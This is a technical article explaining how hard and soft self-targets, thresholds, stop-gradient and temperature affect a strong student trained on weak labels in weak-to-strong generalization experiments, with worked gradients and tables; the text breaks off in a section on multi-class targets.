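# Hard versus soft targets from the student's own predictions in weak-to-strong training

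## What is the strong student trained on, and where do its own predictions enter?

Weak-to-strong training means fine-tuning a capable machine-learning model, the student, on labels produced by a less capable model, the weak supervisor. The supervisor makes mistakes, and a student that fits the labels closely enough will reproduce them. One remedy is to mix each label with the student's own prediction for the same example. That prediction is a probability, say 0.8 for "yes", which can be rounded up to 1 to give a hard target or left at 0.8 to give a soft one. The choice changes the size of the training steps and in some cases their direction.

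### The experiment and its yardstick

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI set up the standard version of the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They first fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the supervisor, on true labels. They then used its predictions on examples it had not seen as weak labels, and fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on these weak labels alone. For language tasks, they split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other, keeping questions about the same passage in the same half. They also turned all 22 language datasets into yes-or-no problems. A multiple-choice question becomes several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer, and the model judges whether that answer is right. Most of the mathematics below therefore needs only two classes.

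Developers now steer language models largely through human ratings of their outputs, which works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, more than any reviewer could reliably check. They could not experiment on a superhuman model, so they used a small model as the teacher, in place of the human, and a large model as the student, in place of the superhuman one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the same substitution with newer models, a teacher of half a billion parameters and a student of four billion.

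Burns and colleagues name two gaps in the analogy. A future model will probably have learned a great deal about how humans judge things, so it may pick up human errors more easily than today's students pick up the errors of a small model. Today's students have also read human-level text on most of these tasks during pretraining, so the knowledge that fine-tuning has to draw out may be unusually easy to reach. The second gap matters particularly for mixing in the student's own predictions, because this can correct a label only where pretraining has already made those predictions better than the label.

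Researchers score the result by performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the supervisor's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on weak labels, and "ceiling" is the same model's accuracy after training on true labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) gives a simple example from SciQ, a set of science questions, with GPT-2 supervising a 14-billion-parameter model. The supervisor scored 64.7%, the student scored 77.9% and the ceiling was 93.4%, so the student recovered 13.2 of the 28.7 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, a PGR of 46%. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

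When the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling is small, small differences in accuracy produce large differences in PGR. With GPT-2 as supervisor, one point of accuracy on SciQ changes PGR by about 3.5 points. When Lang and colleagues used a better supervisor, at 83.8% accuracy, the gap shrank to 9.6 points and one point of accuracy changed PGR by more than 10. PGR also depends heavily on how much effort went into the method. On a chat-preference task, Anthropic found that two researchers tuning earlier methods for a week reached a PGR of 0.23, while a team of AI agents reached 0.97. However, the agents' best method gave no statistically significant gain on a production model.

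Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student trained to fit the weak labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier explanations of why students beat their supervisors by the advantage they attribute to the student: more capacity than the supervisor, stronger or different regularization, or a training run that stops before the student has absorbed all the errors. Students still pick up some of those errors. In the OpenAI experiments, they often agreed with the supervisor on a larger share of test inputs than the supervisor got right, which is possible only if they shared some of its mistakes. Self-targets are an attempt to reduce this copying.

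### Logits, cross-entropy and one gradient

A classifier first produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With two classes only the difference between the logits matters. Call that difference z. The student's probability for "yes" is then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The temperature, T, divides the logits before the softmax. With two classes, this raises the odds to the power 1/T. A prediction of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. At T = 0.5, the odds become 16 to 1 and the probability rises to 0.94. At T = 2, the odds become 2 to 1 and the probability falls to 0.67. As T approaches zero, the prediction becomes a hard 0 or 1 (unless it was exactly 0.5), and as T grows, every prediction approaches 0.5.

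Cross-entropy is the usual measure of how badly the student's probability p fits a target q, where q may be 0, 1 or anything between:

CE = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

For a fixed q, the loss is lowest when p equals q. What training acts on is the slope of the loss with respect to the logit. The derivative of the loss with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), and the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying them cancels the awkward factor and leaves

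gradient = p − q

The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit is p minus the target, where p is the probability the student assigns. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a target above p raises the logit and a target below p lowers it, in proportion to the gap between them. If the student assigns 0.8 and the weak label is 0.3, the gradient is 0.5 and the logit falls. *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (2020) gives a formula for many classes, which has the same form for each logit.

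*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) made temperature a standard tool for training one network on another's outputs. It applies the temperature T to the student's softmax as well as to the target, which puts a factor of 1/T in front of the difference in the gradient. If T reshapes only the target and the student's own output stays at T = 1, the factor disappears and the gradient is p − q again.

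The rule assumes that q stays put, and a self-target does not. The same weights produce both the student's output and the target made from it, so the target can move whenever z moves. Stop-gradient is an instruction to the training software to treat the target as a constant anyway. Without it the gradient gains a second term. Cross-entropy changes with q at the rate −z, so the full expression is

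gradient = (p − q) − z · dq/dz

A rounded prediction has a derivative of zero everywhere except at the threshold where it jumps, so stop-gradient makes no practical difference. A soft prediction has a nonzero derivative, so training on soft self-targets with stop-gradient is a different method from training on them without it, even when the loss is written the same way.

### The blended target

Write w for the probability that the weak supervisor assigns to "yes", s for the self-target, and α for the share of the target that comes from the student. The student then trains to match

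q = (1 − α)w + αs

At α = 0 this is ordinary training on weak labels, and at α = 1 the student trains only on its own predictions. Some authors write two separate losses, one against w with weight 1 − α and one against s with weight α. Their sum is the same loss because cross-entropy is linear in its target. Burns and colleagues note this equivalence for their loss, and *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) notes it for distillation at a temperature of 1.

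The remaining choice is s, which can be the student's prediction after a threshold has turned it into 0 or 1, as in Burns and colleagues' confidence loss. It can also be the student's unmodified probability, or that probability sharpened or flattened by a temperature. The prediction can instead come from another copy of the model, typically one frozen before fine-tuning so that the target does not shift as the student learns. One can round or temper a frozen copy's prediction in the same ways. The table works through one example with w = 0.3, p = 0.8 and α = 0.5.

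| Self-target | s | Blended target q | Gradient p − q |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (weak label alone, α = 0) | – | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Hard, threshold at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Soft | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Soft, sharpened with T = 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Soft, flattened with T = 2 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Frozen copy that assigns 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

These gradients assume stop-gradient, so the target is treated as a constant. They are all positive at α = 0.5, so every version still pulls the student towards the weak label, but less strongly. If α rises to 0.75, the hard target rises to 0.825, which is above p, and the student becomes more confident in its disagreement. The soft target rises only to 0.675, which still pulls the student towards the weak label.

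Some methods that use the student's predictions don't fit the formula with a single α. Lang and colleagues choose the target separately for each question. If a trained classifier gives a high probability that the strong model can answer correctly, they use only the model's own label. Otherwise, they use a smoothed version of the weak label. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the Anthropic experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe a method that combines a frozen copy's predictions with the weak labels through Bayes' rule rather than by averaging.

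The word "soft" causes some confusion here because the weak label can also be hard or soft. In the language experiments of Burns and colleagues, the weak labels were soft (the supervisor's unrounded class probabilities), while the self-target in the confidence loss was hard. On chess puzzles, the weak label was the single move the supervisor rated most likely, so it was hard. A test that rounds w but leaves s unchanged therefore gives no direct evidence about how to treat s, which is the question here.

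The best-known argument for soft labels is also about w. Hinton and colleagues argued that soft targets with high entropy carry much more information per example than hard ones and make the gradient vary less between examples. In their test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the soft outputs of a larger network. But those outputs came from a different, better model and contained information the small network lacked. A student's current probability contains only what the student has already computed, so keeping it soft needs a different justification.

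### Where self-targets come from

The idea is much older than weak-to-strong training, and it began with unlabeled examples. In 2004 Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, added an entropy penalty to supervised training to reward confident predictions on unlabeled data. They reasoned that unlabeled examples are informative mainly when the classes overlap little, so a good classifier should seldom be undecided. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, used a simpler method, which treats the most probable class as the true label and recomputes it at every update. Lee called this equivalent to entropy regularization, but although both push the prediction in the same direction, the size of the push at each value of p differs. Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision*, define pseudo-labels broadly enough to include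 both rounded and unrounded predictions, and count distillation in the same family. Most important here, Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, used self-targets on examples that did have labels, some of them wrong. Their target is a weighted average of the given label and the network's current prediction, in a hard and a soft version, which is the blended target above in other notation. (Their β is the weight on the label, so it equals 1 − α, and their T multiplies the logits instead of dividing them, so an infinite T gives the hard version.) They described the soft version as equivalent to an entropy penalty, which is true only if the gradient flows through the target. They also warned that a learner too skeptical of its labels may become "delusional", and so treated the weight between label and prediction as something to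 balance carefully.

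## What does a thresholded hard target do?

The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues blends the weak label with a hard target made by rounding the student's own prediction. The effect of the rounding depends on the threshold, which changes from batch to batch, and on α, which starts at zero and grows during training.

### One step of the confidence loss

In the language experiments, Burns and colleagues used batches of 32 examples. At each step the student assigns every example in the batch a probability p of "yes". The algorithm picks a threshold t so that exactly half of these probabilities lie above it, and rounds:

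s = 1 if p > t, otherwise s = 0

The 16 examples with the highest probabilities get a self-target of 1 and the other 16 get 0. The loss for each example adds a cross-entropy against the weak label to one against the self-target:

L = (1 − α) · CE(p, w) + α · CE(p, s)

This equals a single cross-entropy against the blended target q = (1 − α)w + αs, so the gradient is again p − q.

The weight α rises linearly from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training and then stays there. The maximum is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods only on smaller models and on eight of the 22 datasets, so these values may not be the best for a given task.

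Because the threshold changes with the batch, the self-target can differ from the student's own answer. Suppose the student favours "yes" on most of a batch, so the threshold is 0.7, and both models assign "yes" a probability of 0.6 on one example. The self-target is then 0. At α = 0.5 the blended target is 0.3 and the gradient is 0.3, which pushes the student towards "no" although both models favour "yes". A fixed threshold of 0.5 would give a self-target of 1 and a blended target of 0.8, which would push the student towards "yes". The batch threshold preserves the student's ranking of the examples but discards its overall tendency to answer "yes".

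### The released code

The code that Burns and colleagues published follows the same plan but differs in several details. According to its documentation, the settings are not exactly those of the paper, but the results are qualitatively similar when the models differ greatly in size and the results are averaged over several random seeds.

The code's threshold is more general than the paper's. The code averages the weak labels in the batch and gives that share of the examples a self-target of 1. If the weak labels average 0.3, the 30% of examples with the highest "yes" probabilities get a 1. (The code computes the cutoff as a quantile of the "no" probabilities.) When the average is 0.5, this matches the paper's rule. The paper recommends the same adjustment for imbalanced classes in a footnote. The code also applies a stop-gradient to the self-target, which changes nothing for a rounded prediction.

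The code's warm-up is quite different from the paper's. During the first 10% of training, the code sets α to the elapsed fraction of training times 0.5, so α rises from 0 to 0.05. It then jumps to 0.5 in a single step, because the code doesn't divide the elapsed fraction by the length of the warm-up, as a linear ramp would. With 10,000 weakly labeled examples, batches of 32 and two passes over the data, training takes 625 steps. The paper's schedule would raise α steadily for the first 125 steps. In the code, α is still below 0.05 at step 62 and is 0.5 from step 63 on. The code's default maximum is 0.5 for every model, including the largest.

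The paper and the code also start the classification head (the last layer, which turns the model's internal representation into two logits) from different weights. In the paper, the head starts from the weights that the pretrained model uses to predict the tokens "0" and "1". In the code, it starts at zero, so every prediction at the first step is exactly 0.5. All 32 examples tie, and the code's tie-breaking rule gives each a self-target of "no". This does no harm because α is zero at that step.

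### What the threshold assumes about the classes

Labeling half of each batch "yes" makes sense if about half of the right answers are "yes", as in the datasets Burns and colleagues built. They kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers to each multiple-choice question. If one class made up more than 55% of a dataset, they randomly dropped examples of that class until the classes were even.

The constraint guards against a student that gives the same answer to everything. Suppose a student assigns more than 0.5 to "yes" on every example. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, every self-target is 1, and at α = 0.5 every blended target is at least 0.5, even if the weak label is a firm "no". Nothing in the loss would then push the student back toward answering "no". The batch threshold prevents this by assigning a self-target of 0 to half the examples. Burns and colleagues found that the balancing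 had a small or neutral effect for most model pairs and datasets and a significant benefit in a few settings, which is roughly what one would expect of a safeguard against an occasional failure.

The safeguard makes some targets wrong even when the dataset is perfectly balanced, because individual batches often are not. If examples arrive independently with an even chance of "yes", a batch of 32 contains exactly 16 "yes" examples only 14% of the time, and the count is off by 2.2 on average. About 7% of the self-targets would therefore be wrong even for a student that ranked every example correctly. This share rises to 14% with batches of eight, 19% with batches of four and 25% with batches of two. In a batch of one, the prediction is its own median, so it never exceeds the threshold and the self-target is always "no".

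Tiny batches are common because a large model may leave memory for only one example at a time. The OpenAI code runs the model on small pieces of the batch but gathers all the logits before it computes the threshold and the loss. EleutherAI's *weak to strong*, which reports experiments with open models, set the threshold to the median of the last 32 predictions. This requires storing only a short list of past outputs.

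The half-and-half rule mislabels many examples when the classes are skewed. If only 10% of the right answers are "yes", a batch of 32 holds about three of them, but the rule assigns a self-target of 1 to 16 examples. At least 40% of the self-targets in a typical batch are then wrong, even if the student ranks the examples perfectly. If the weak supervisor assigns only 0.05 to "yes" on one of the mislabeled examples, the blended target at α = 0.5 is 0.525, so a clear and correct "no" becomes a weak "yes". Burns and colleagues report negative results with confidence losses on highly imbalanced data, and also when they left out the balancing.

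The quantile in the code fixes this as long as the weak labels have the right average. Calibrated probabilities do, because their mean equals the true share of "yes" answers, and Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated. The student's own ranking determines which examples get a 1, but the share of 1s comes directly from the supervisor, so a supervisor biased toward "yes" passes that bias on to the student. If the weak labels average 0.3 on data with 10% "yes" answers, at least 20% of the self-targets are wrong.

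With many classes, a batch is too small to reflect the class proportions. A batch of 32, for example, cannot include all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image dataset, so one cannot hold each batch to the right mix. Burns and colleagues say their balancing is practical only with few classes, and the released function stops with an error unless there are exactly two. One can still use the student's top class as a hard self-target without balancing, but this loses the protection against a student that overuses some classes. Balancing is even harder for generated text, because each position offers a choice among tens of thousands of tokens and the right proportions change with the context, so there is no fixed share of "positive" tokens to enforce. For such tasks, Burns and colleagues suggest a target that multiplies the two models' probabilities, since it treats each example separately.

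### When a disagreement can last

In the previous section's worked example, the student assigned probability 0.8 to an answer whose weak label was 0.3. With a hard self-target and α = 0.5, the gradient was 0.15, so the student moved towards the weak label. To find where that movement ends, assume that training can set each example's logit freely, that the threshold is 0.5 and that α has stopped changing. Let w be the weak probability of the class the student prefers, and p the student's own probability for it.

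As long as p stays above 0.5, the self-target is 1 and the blended target is a constant:

q = (1 − α)w + α

Gradient descent moves p towards q. If q is above 0.5, p settles there and the student keeps its answer. If q is below 0.5, p falls until it crosses the threshold. The self-target then switches to 0, the blended target drops to (1 − α)w, and the student settles on the supervisor's answer. The disagreement therefore lasts only if (1 − α)w + α > 0.5, which rearranges to

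w > (1 − 2α) / (2 − 2α)

At α = 0.2 the bound is 0.375. At α = 0.5 it is 0, so any disagreement can last if the supervisor gives the student's answer some probability. With w = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the student's probability for its answer settles at 0.6, whereas plain training would take it to 0.2. The table extends this example to other values of α, keeping w = 0.2.

| α | Disagreement lasts if w exceeds | Student settles at, if it starts above 0.5 | Student settles at, if it starts below 0.5 |
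|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | no limit | 0.80 | 0.05 |

When α is small, the student still adopts the supervisor's answer despite the hard self-target, and ends up slightly more confident in it than it would under plain training. Once α passes 0.375, the example has two resting points, and the student ends at the one on its own side of the threshold. When α is at least 0.5, this is true for every soft weak label, so the weak label can no longer change the student's answer on that example, only its confidence. At α = 0.5, that confidence ranges from just above 0.5 to 1.

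The paper's two maximum values of α lead to clearly different results when the supervisor is nearly certain. With w = 0.01, a student that disagrees settles at 0.505 if α = 0.5, and at about 0.75 if α = 0.75. A prediction of 0.505 is so close to the threshold that a small disturbance could push it to the other side.

The same reasoning covers many classes if the self-target is the student's top class. The student keeps its answer if the supervisor's probability for every rival class exceeds its probability for the student's class by less than α / (1 − α). This limit is 0.25 at α = 0.2 and 1 at α = 0.5, and no soft label has a gap as large as 1. A batch threshold t changes the two-class condition, so that an example stays in the upper half only if w exceeds (t − α) / (1 − α), which is 0.4 at α = 0.5 and t = 0.7.

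The calculations above treat each logit separately. A real network shares its parameters across examples, so an update for one question also changes the answers to similar questions. If the network cannot tell ten questions apart, and eight have a weak label of 0.8 while two have a mistaken 0.2, plain training settles at the average, 0.68, and the network already answers the two mislabeled questions correctly. Adding the hard self-target at α = 0.5 only raises the confidence to 0.84. The self-target can change the answer when the supervisor is wrong on most of a group of similar questions, because the average then favors the error.

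The agreement rates that Burns and colleagues measured are consistent with this. On the language tasks, the confidence loss made students agree with their supervisors significantly less often on test examples, mainly where the supervisor was wrong. In a few of the most successful settings, students agreed with the true answers more often than with their supervisors.

### Why α starts near zero

When an example has two resting points, the student's prediction when α increases determines which one it reaches. Suppose two students assign 0.55 and 0.45 to the right answer, the weak label is 0.2, and α jumps to 0.5. The first student's prediction rises to 0.6, its blended target, while the second's falls to its target of 0.1. Their predictions, initially 0.1 apart, end up 0.5 apart, and the second student is more confident in the error than the supervisor was.

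A large α from the first step would therefore lock in whatever answers the student starts with, which may have little to do with the task. In the released code, the zero head gives no answer until some training on weak labels has changed it. In the paper's version, the first predictions depend on how likely the pretrained model is to write "1" rather than "0", which need not match "yes" and "no" on the task. The batch threshold makes this worse because it assigns 1 to half the examples and 0 to the other half even when the predictions are nearly identical. Starting with α near zero lets the student first learn from the weak labels what it should predict.

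Raising α too late also makes the self-target less useful. Burns and colleagues found that students learning from a weak model often improve for a while and then begin to pick up its errors. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy at predicting which chatbot reply people prefer often began to fall well before it had seen all the data once. Students learn errors sooner when the errors follow a simple rule. When the researchers made synthetic labels that were wrong on the longest prompts, students overfitted much sooner than they did with a real supervisor's labels. The self-target helps most if α grows after the student has grasped the task and before it has learned the supervisor's mistakes.

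The bound above gives the point in training at which a disagreement becomes safe, meaning that it can last. On the paper's schedule with a maximum α of 0.5, a disagreement with w = 0.4 becomes safe once α reaches 0.17, about 7% of the way through training. This point comes later when the supervisor is more certain, at 15% for w = 0.2 and 18% for w = 0.1. Raising the maximum to 0.75 moves the point for w = 0.2 from 15% to 10%. In the released code, nearly every disagreement is unprotected for the first 10% of training, and then all of them become safe at once.

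One measurement suggests that the schedule works reasonably well for large capability gaps. Burns and colleagues compared the best checkpoint according to true labels with the best according to weak labels. The difference shows how much a student loses because, without true labels, nobody can tell when it starts to copy errors. It was 15 points of PGR with plain training and about 5 with the confidence loss. The comparison covers the whole recipe, so it doesn't show the separate effects of the warm-up, the threshold and the size of α.

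## What changes when the student's prediction is left soft or its temperature is changed?

The effect of a soft self-target depends mainly on whether stop-gradient is used. With stop-gradient, a soft self-target at T = 1 does almost nothing. Without it, the same target becomes an entropy penalty, which has little effect on examples where the student is undecided and the strongest effect where the student is about 82% sure. A temperature below 1 restores some of the hard target's effect, while a temperature above 1 usually works against it.

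### Why a soft target with stop-gradient cancels out

If s = p and the software treats s as a constant, the gradient of the blended loss is

p − (1 − α)w − αp = (1 − α)(p − w)

The soft self-target adds nothing to the gradient, which is the ordinary step towards the weak label multiplied by 1 − α. In the earlier example with w = 0.3 and p = 0.8, raising α from 0.5 to 0.75 halves the gradient from 0.25 to 0.125. Raising α never reverses the gradient's sign, and the student still settles at p = w. The factor 1 − α is the same for correct and incorrect weak labels, so the self-target gives no special protection against the incorrect ones.

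Under plain gradient descent, this amounts to a lower learning rate. At α = 0.5, 625 steps move the student about as far as 312 ordinary steps. This could help in the same way that stopping early would, because students often learn the supervisor's errors late in training. With Adam, the optimizer that EleutherAI used, even this slowdown mostly disappears, because Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size.

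Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, make the same point about a classifier that labels new data for itself. Its current parameters, whatever they are, already minimize the loss on its own soft labels, so training "may never update the parameters". They remedy this by rounding the soft labels to hard ones, which they call "label sharpening". Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, reach the same result in a simplified model with two data points, where learning stops if the target and student have equal temperatures.

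If the loss divides both sets of logits by the same temperature T, the self-target still equals the student's tempered output, so the gradient is zero at any value of T. Distillation recipes often multiply the loss by T² to make up for the smaller gradients that a high temperature causes, as *DomainAdaptor* (2023) does when it adapts image classifiers to unlabeled test images. That scaling has no effect here because the gradient is already zero.

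The cancellation requires the target and the output to be identical. They can differ if the model trains with dropout, which switches off random units, or if the target comes from an older or frozen copy of the model. Kumar and colleagues used dropout in their neural-network experiments, which may explain why soft labels still helped slightly.

Balancing the classes also prevents the cancellation. In *Self-Training with Differentiable Teacher*, Zuo, Yu and colleagues (2021) divide each class's probability by that class's total over the batch and rescale the results to sum to 1. Suppose the student's average probability of "yes" in a batch is 0.7 and one example has p = 0.6. At T = 1, the balanced target is (0.6/0.7) / (0.6/0.7 + 0.4/0.3), or 0.39. This target pushes the student towards "no". The batch threshold in the confidence loss would do the same, but here the push is proportional to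 how far the example falls below the average.

### Without stop-gradient, an entropy penalty

The cross-entropy of a prediction with itself is its entropy:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

If the gradient flows through the target as well as the output, the self-term contributes −p(1 − p) · logit(p), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) is the same quantity as z. The full gradient is

(1 − α)(p − w) − αp(1 − p) · logit(p)

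EleutherAI writes this loss as (1 − α)CE + αH and describes it as the result of leaving the student's predictions soft. As with Reed and colleagues' soft version, that description is correct only without a stop-gradient. Other papers use CE + λH, which is the same loss up to an overall scale if λ = α / (1 − α). For example, α = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1, and α = 0.75 to λ = 3.

A reversed sign can reverse the penalty, and using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of cross-entropy can remove it. Burns and colleagues tried an entropy loss meant to push predictions away from 0.5, but their appendix prints it as p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). This is negative entropy, so minimizing it would push predictions towards 0.5. KL divergence equals cross-entropy minus the entropy of the target, so the two have the same gradient when the target is constant. But the KL divergence of a prediction from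 itself is always zero, so a self-term written with KL has no effect at T = 1, with or without stop-gradient.

The entropy penalty and the hard target both push the student towards its preferred answer, but the entropy penalty acts mostly on examples where the student is already confident, while the hard target acts mostly on those where it is unsure. For p above 0.5, the hard target's push on the logit is 1 − p and the entropy penalty's is p(1 − p) · logit(p), both before multiplication by α. At p = 0.55, the hard target's push is 0.45 and the entropy penalty's is only 0.05. The two are equal at about p = 0.78. At p = 0.95, the hard target's push has fallen to 0.05, while the entropy penalty's is still 0.14.

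Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues (2021), in *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation*, compared hard targets with an entropy penalty for classifiers that adapt to corrupted images without labels. They object to hard targets because the least reliable predictions produce the largest updates. They found that the push from the entropy penalty peaks at 0.22, when the predicted probability is about 0.82. They see a weaker form of the same problem here, since most predictions are above 0.82 late in training and the less certain ones have the most influence.

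Their alternative is a loss whose gradient stays at magnitude 1 however confident the prediction is. This suits their setting because there are no labels to contradict the model. In a blended loss with α at 0.5 or more, that constant gradient would outweigh any weak label, and the student's confidence would grow without limit.

In *Segmentation with mixed supervision*, Liu, Desrosiers and colleagues (2021) prefer the entropy penalty for outlining organs in medical scans when only some of the training images have full labels. They argue that hard targets reinforce uncertain guesses early in training and can produce errors that the model never recovers from. The entropy penalty has little effect on such guesses, so the rest of the loss dominates. In weak-to-strong training, the rest of the loss comes from the weak labels, so the entropy penalty has a kind of built-in warm-up. If every prediction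 starts at 0.5, as in the released OpenAI code, the penalty has no effect until the weak labels have moved the student's predictions.

The same property makes the entropy penalty poor at preserving the student's answer. With w = 0.3, p = 0.8 and α = 0.5 again, the gradient starts at 0.14 with the entropy penalty and 0.15 with the hard target. As p falls, the hard target's pull toward the student's answer strengthens, and p settles at 0.65. The entropy penalty's pull weakens, and p falls below 0.5. The penalty then pushes toward the supervisor's answer, and p ends at about 0.10. The student now gives the supervisor's answer a probability of about 0.90, although the supervisor gave it only 0.70.

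### Changing the temperature of the target alone

Dividing only the target's logits by T, and keeping stop-gradient, gives a self-target that differs from p:

s = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

The push on the logit is s − p, the target minus the student's prediction. Near p = 0.5 it is approximately (1/T − 1)(p − 0.5), so it is away from 0.5 when T is below 1, zero when T = 1, and towards 0.5 when T is above 1. At T = 0.5, the sharpened target acts on examples with p near 0.5 almost exactly as the entropy penalty does. On confident examples its push is weaker than the penalty's. At p = 0.95, it is 0.05, compared with 0.14 for the penalty.

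As T falls to 0, the sharpened target becomes the hard target with a threshold of 0.5. Reed and colleagues described this family of targets but tested only its two ends, the soft target at T = 1 and the hard target. Predictions near the threshold approach the hard target slowly. At T = 0.25, a prediction of 0.8 becomes 0.996, but a prediction of 0.55 becomes only 0.69, and it reaches only 0.88 at T = 0.1. A low temperature therefore nearly rounds clear predictions but leaves those near 0.5 soft. It also avoids the hard target's sudden jump from 0 to 1 when a prediction crosses the threshold.

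Temperatures above 1 make the student less confident even when it agrees with the supervisor. With w = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the student's prediction ends at 0.9 under plain training but at 0.77 with a self-target at T = 2. As T grows, the method approaches label smoothing, which mixes each label with equal probabilities for all classes, regardless of the student's prediction.

These signs assume stop-gradient. Rusak and colleagues studied training with and without it in a two-point model with a linear student and no outside labels. With the student's own temperature at 1, they proved that training with stop-gradient does not collapse into indecision if the target's temperature is below 1. Without stop-gradient, the limit is 2. Between 1 and 2, the same loss can have opposite effects depending on whether stop-gradient is used. At p = 0.55 and T = 1.5, for example, the push is about 0.017 in both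 cases, but it is towards 0.5 with stop-gradient and away from 0.5 without it. In their tests on corrupted images, the temperature ranges where training helped or hurt roughly matched these limits.

*Improving self-training under distribution shifts via anchored confidence with theoretical guarantees* (2024) tested a method that combines a model's predictions from different points in training. It compared hard predictions with soft ones at temperatures of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5, and the soft ones did worse across these temperatures. The paper suggests that as the model grows more confident late in training, its later soft predictions outweigh useful earlier ones. That explanation does not apply to a target made from the current prediction alone. The lowest temperature tested was 0.5, at which predictions between nearly tied classes are still very soft, so the results do not show how a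 nearly hard target would have done.

### How well each target protects a disagreement

The method used earlier for the hard target also works for soft targets. It treats each example's logit as free to move and determines when the student can keep an answer that differs from the supervisor's. As before, w is the weak supervisor's probability for the student's preferred class, and it is below 0.5.

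Under the entropy penalty, the student keeps its answer only if there is some p above 0.5 at which the penalty's push exceeds the pull of the weak label:

αp(1 − p) · logit(p) > (1 − α)(p − w)

When p is close to 0.5, the left side is about α(p − 0.5), and the right side is (1 − α)(p − 0.5) plus a positive amount that grows as the supervisor disagrees more strongly. If α is 0.5 or less, the right side is larger at every p, so no disagreement lasts. At α = 0.75, the penalty is most able to preserve the student's answer at p = 0.77, where it can do so if w is above about 0.13.

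For a sharpened target with stop-gradient, the corresponding condition is

(1 − α)w + αs > p

Near 0.5, s changes 1/T times as fast as p, so the left side can catch up with p only if α/T is greater than 1. A disagreement can therefore last only if T is below α, and w must also be high enough. At α = 0.5, the lower limit on w is about 0.36 when T = 0.25 and still about 0.20 when T = 0.1, compared with 0 for the hard target.

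The table puts these results together. A positive push is towards the student's preferred answer, before multiplication by α.

| Self-target | Push at p = 0.55 | Push at p = 0.80 | Push at p = 0.95 | Disagreement can last at α = 0.5 | Disagreement can last at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, threshold at 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 | if w > 0 | always |
| Sharpened, T = 0.25, stop-gradient | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.05 | if w > 0.36 | always |
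| Sharpened, T = 0.5, stop-gradient | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.05 | never | if w > 0.26 |
| Soft, T = 1, stop-gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | never | never |
| Soft, T = 1, no stop-gradient (entropy penalty) | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.14 | never | if w > 0.13 |
| Flattened, T = 2, stop-gradient | −0.02 | −0.13 | −0.14 | never | never |

Even where a disagreement can last, a soft target preserves the student's answer only if the student starts out confident enough in it. With α = 0.75 and w = 0.2, a hard target protects any answer whose probability starts above 0.5 and brings it to 0.80. The entropy penalty protects only answers that start above about 0.67, and brings them to 0.86. Under the penalty, a student that starts at 0.6 loses its answer and ends at about 0.015, close to certainty in the supervisor's answer. The higher threshold is useful if the student's weak preferences are mostly noise and its strong ones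 mostly right, but harmful if the student often knows the right answer with little confidence.

At α = 0.5, which is EleutherAI's default and the usual maximum in the confidence loss, replacing the hard target with an entropy penalty both softens the target and removes all protection for the student's disagreements with the weak labels. A fair comparison would therefore tune α separately for each target.

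Reed and colleagues found that the best α on handwritten digits was 0.2 for the hard target and 0.05 for the soft one. Both values are too small to preserve a disagreement with a firm 0-or-1 label on a free logit, so any benefit from the targets there must have come through the parameters that the network shares across examples.

### More than two classes

With two classes, the only extra information in a soft target is the student's confidence in its answer. With more classes, a soft target also shows how the student divides the remaining probability among the other answers. Suppose the student assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to classes A, B and C. The hard target is 1, 0 and 0, so training on it raises A's logit with a push of 0.5 and lowers those of B and C with pushes of 0.4 and 0.1. The hard target doesn't show that A and B were nearly tied, and B, the runner-up, gets the largest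 downward push.

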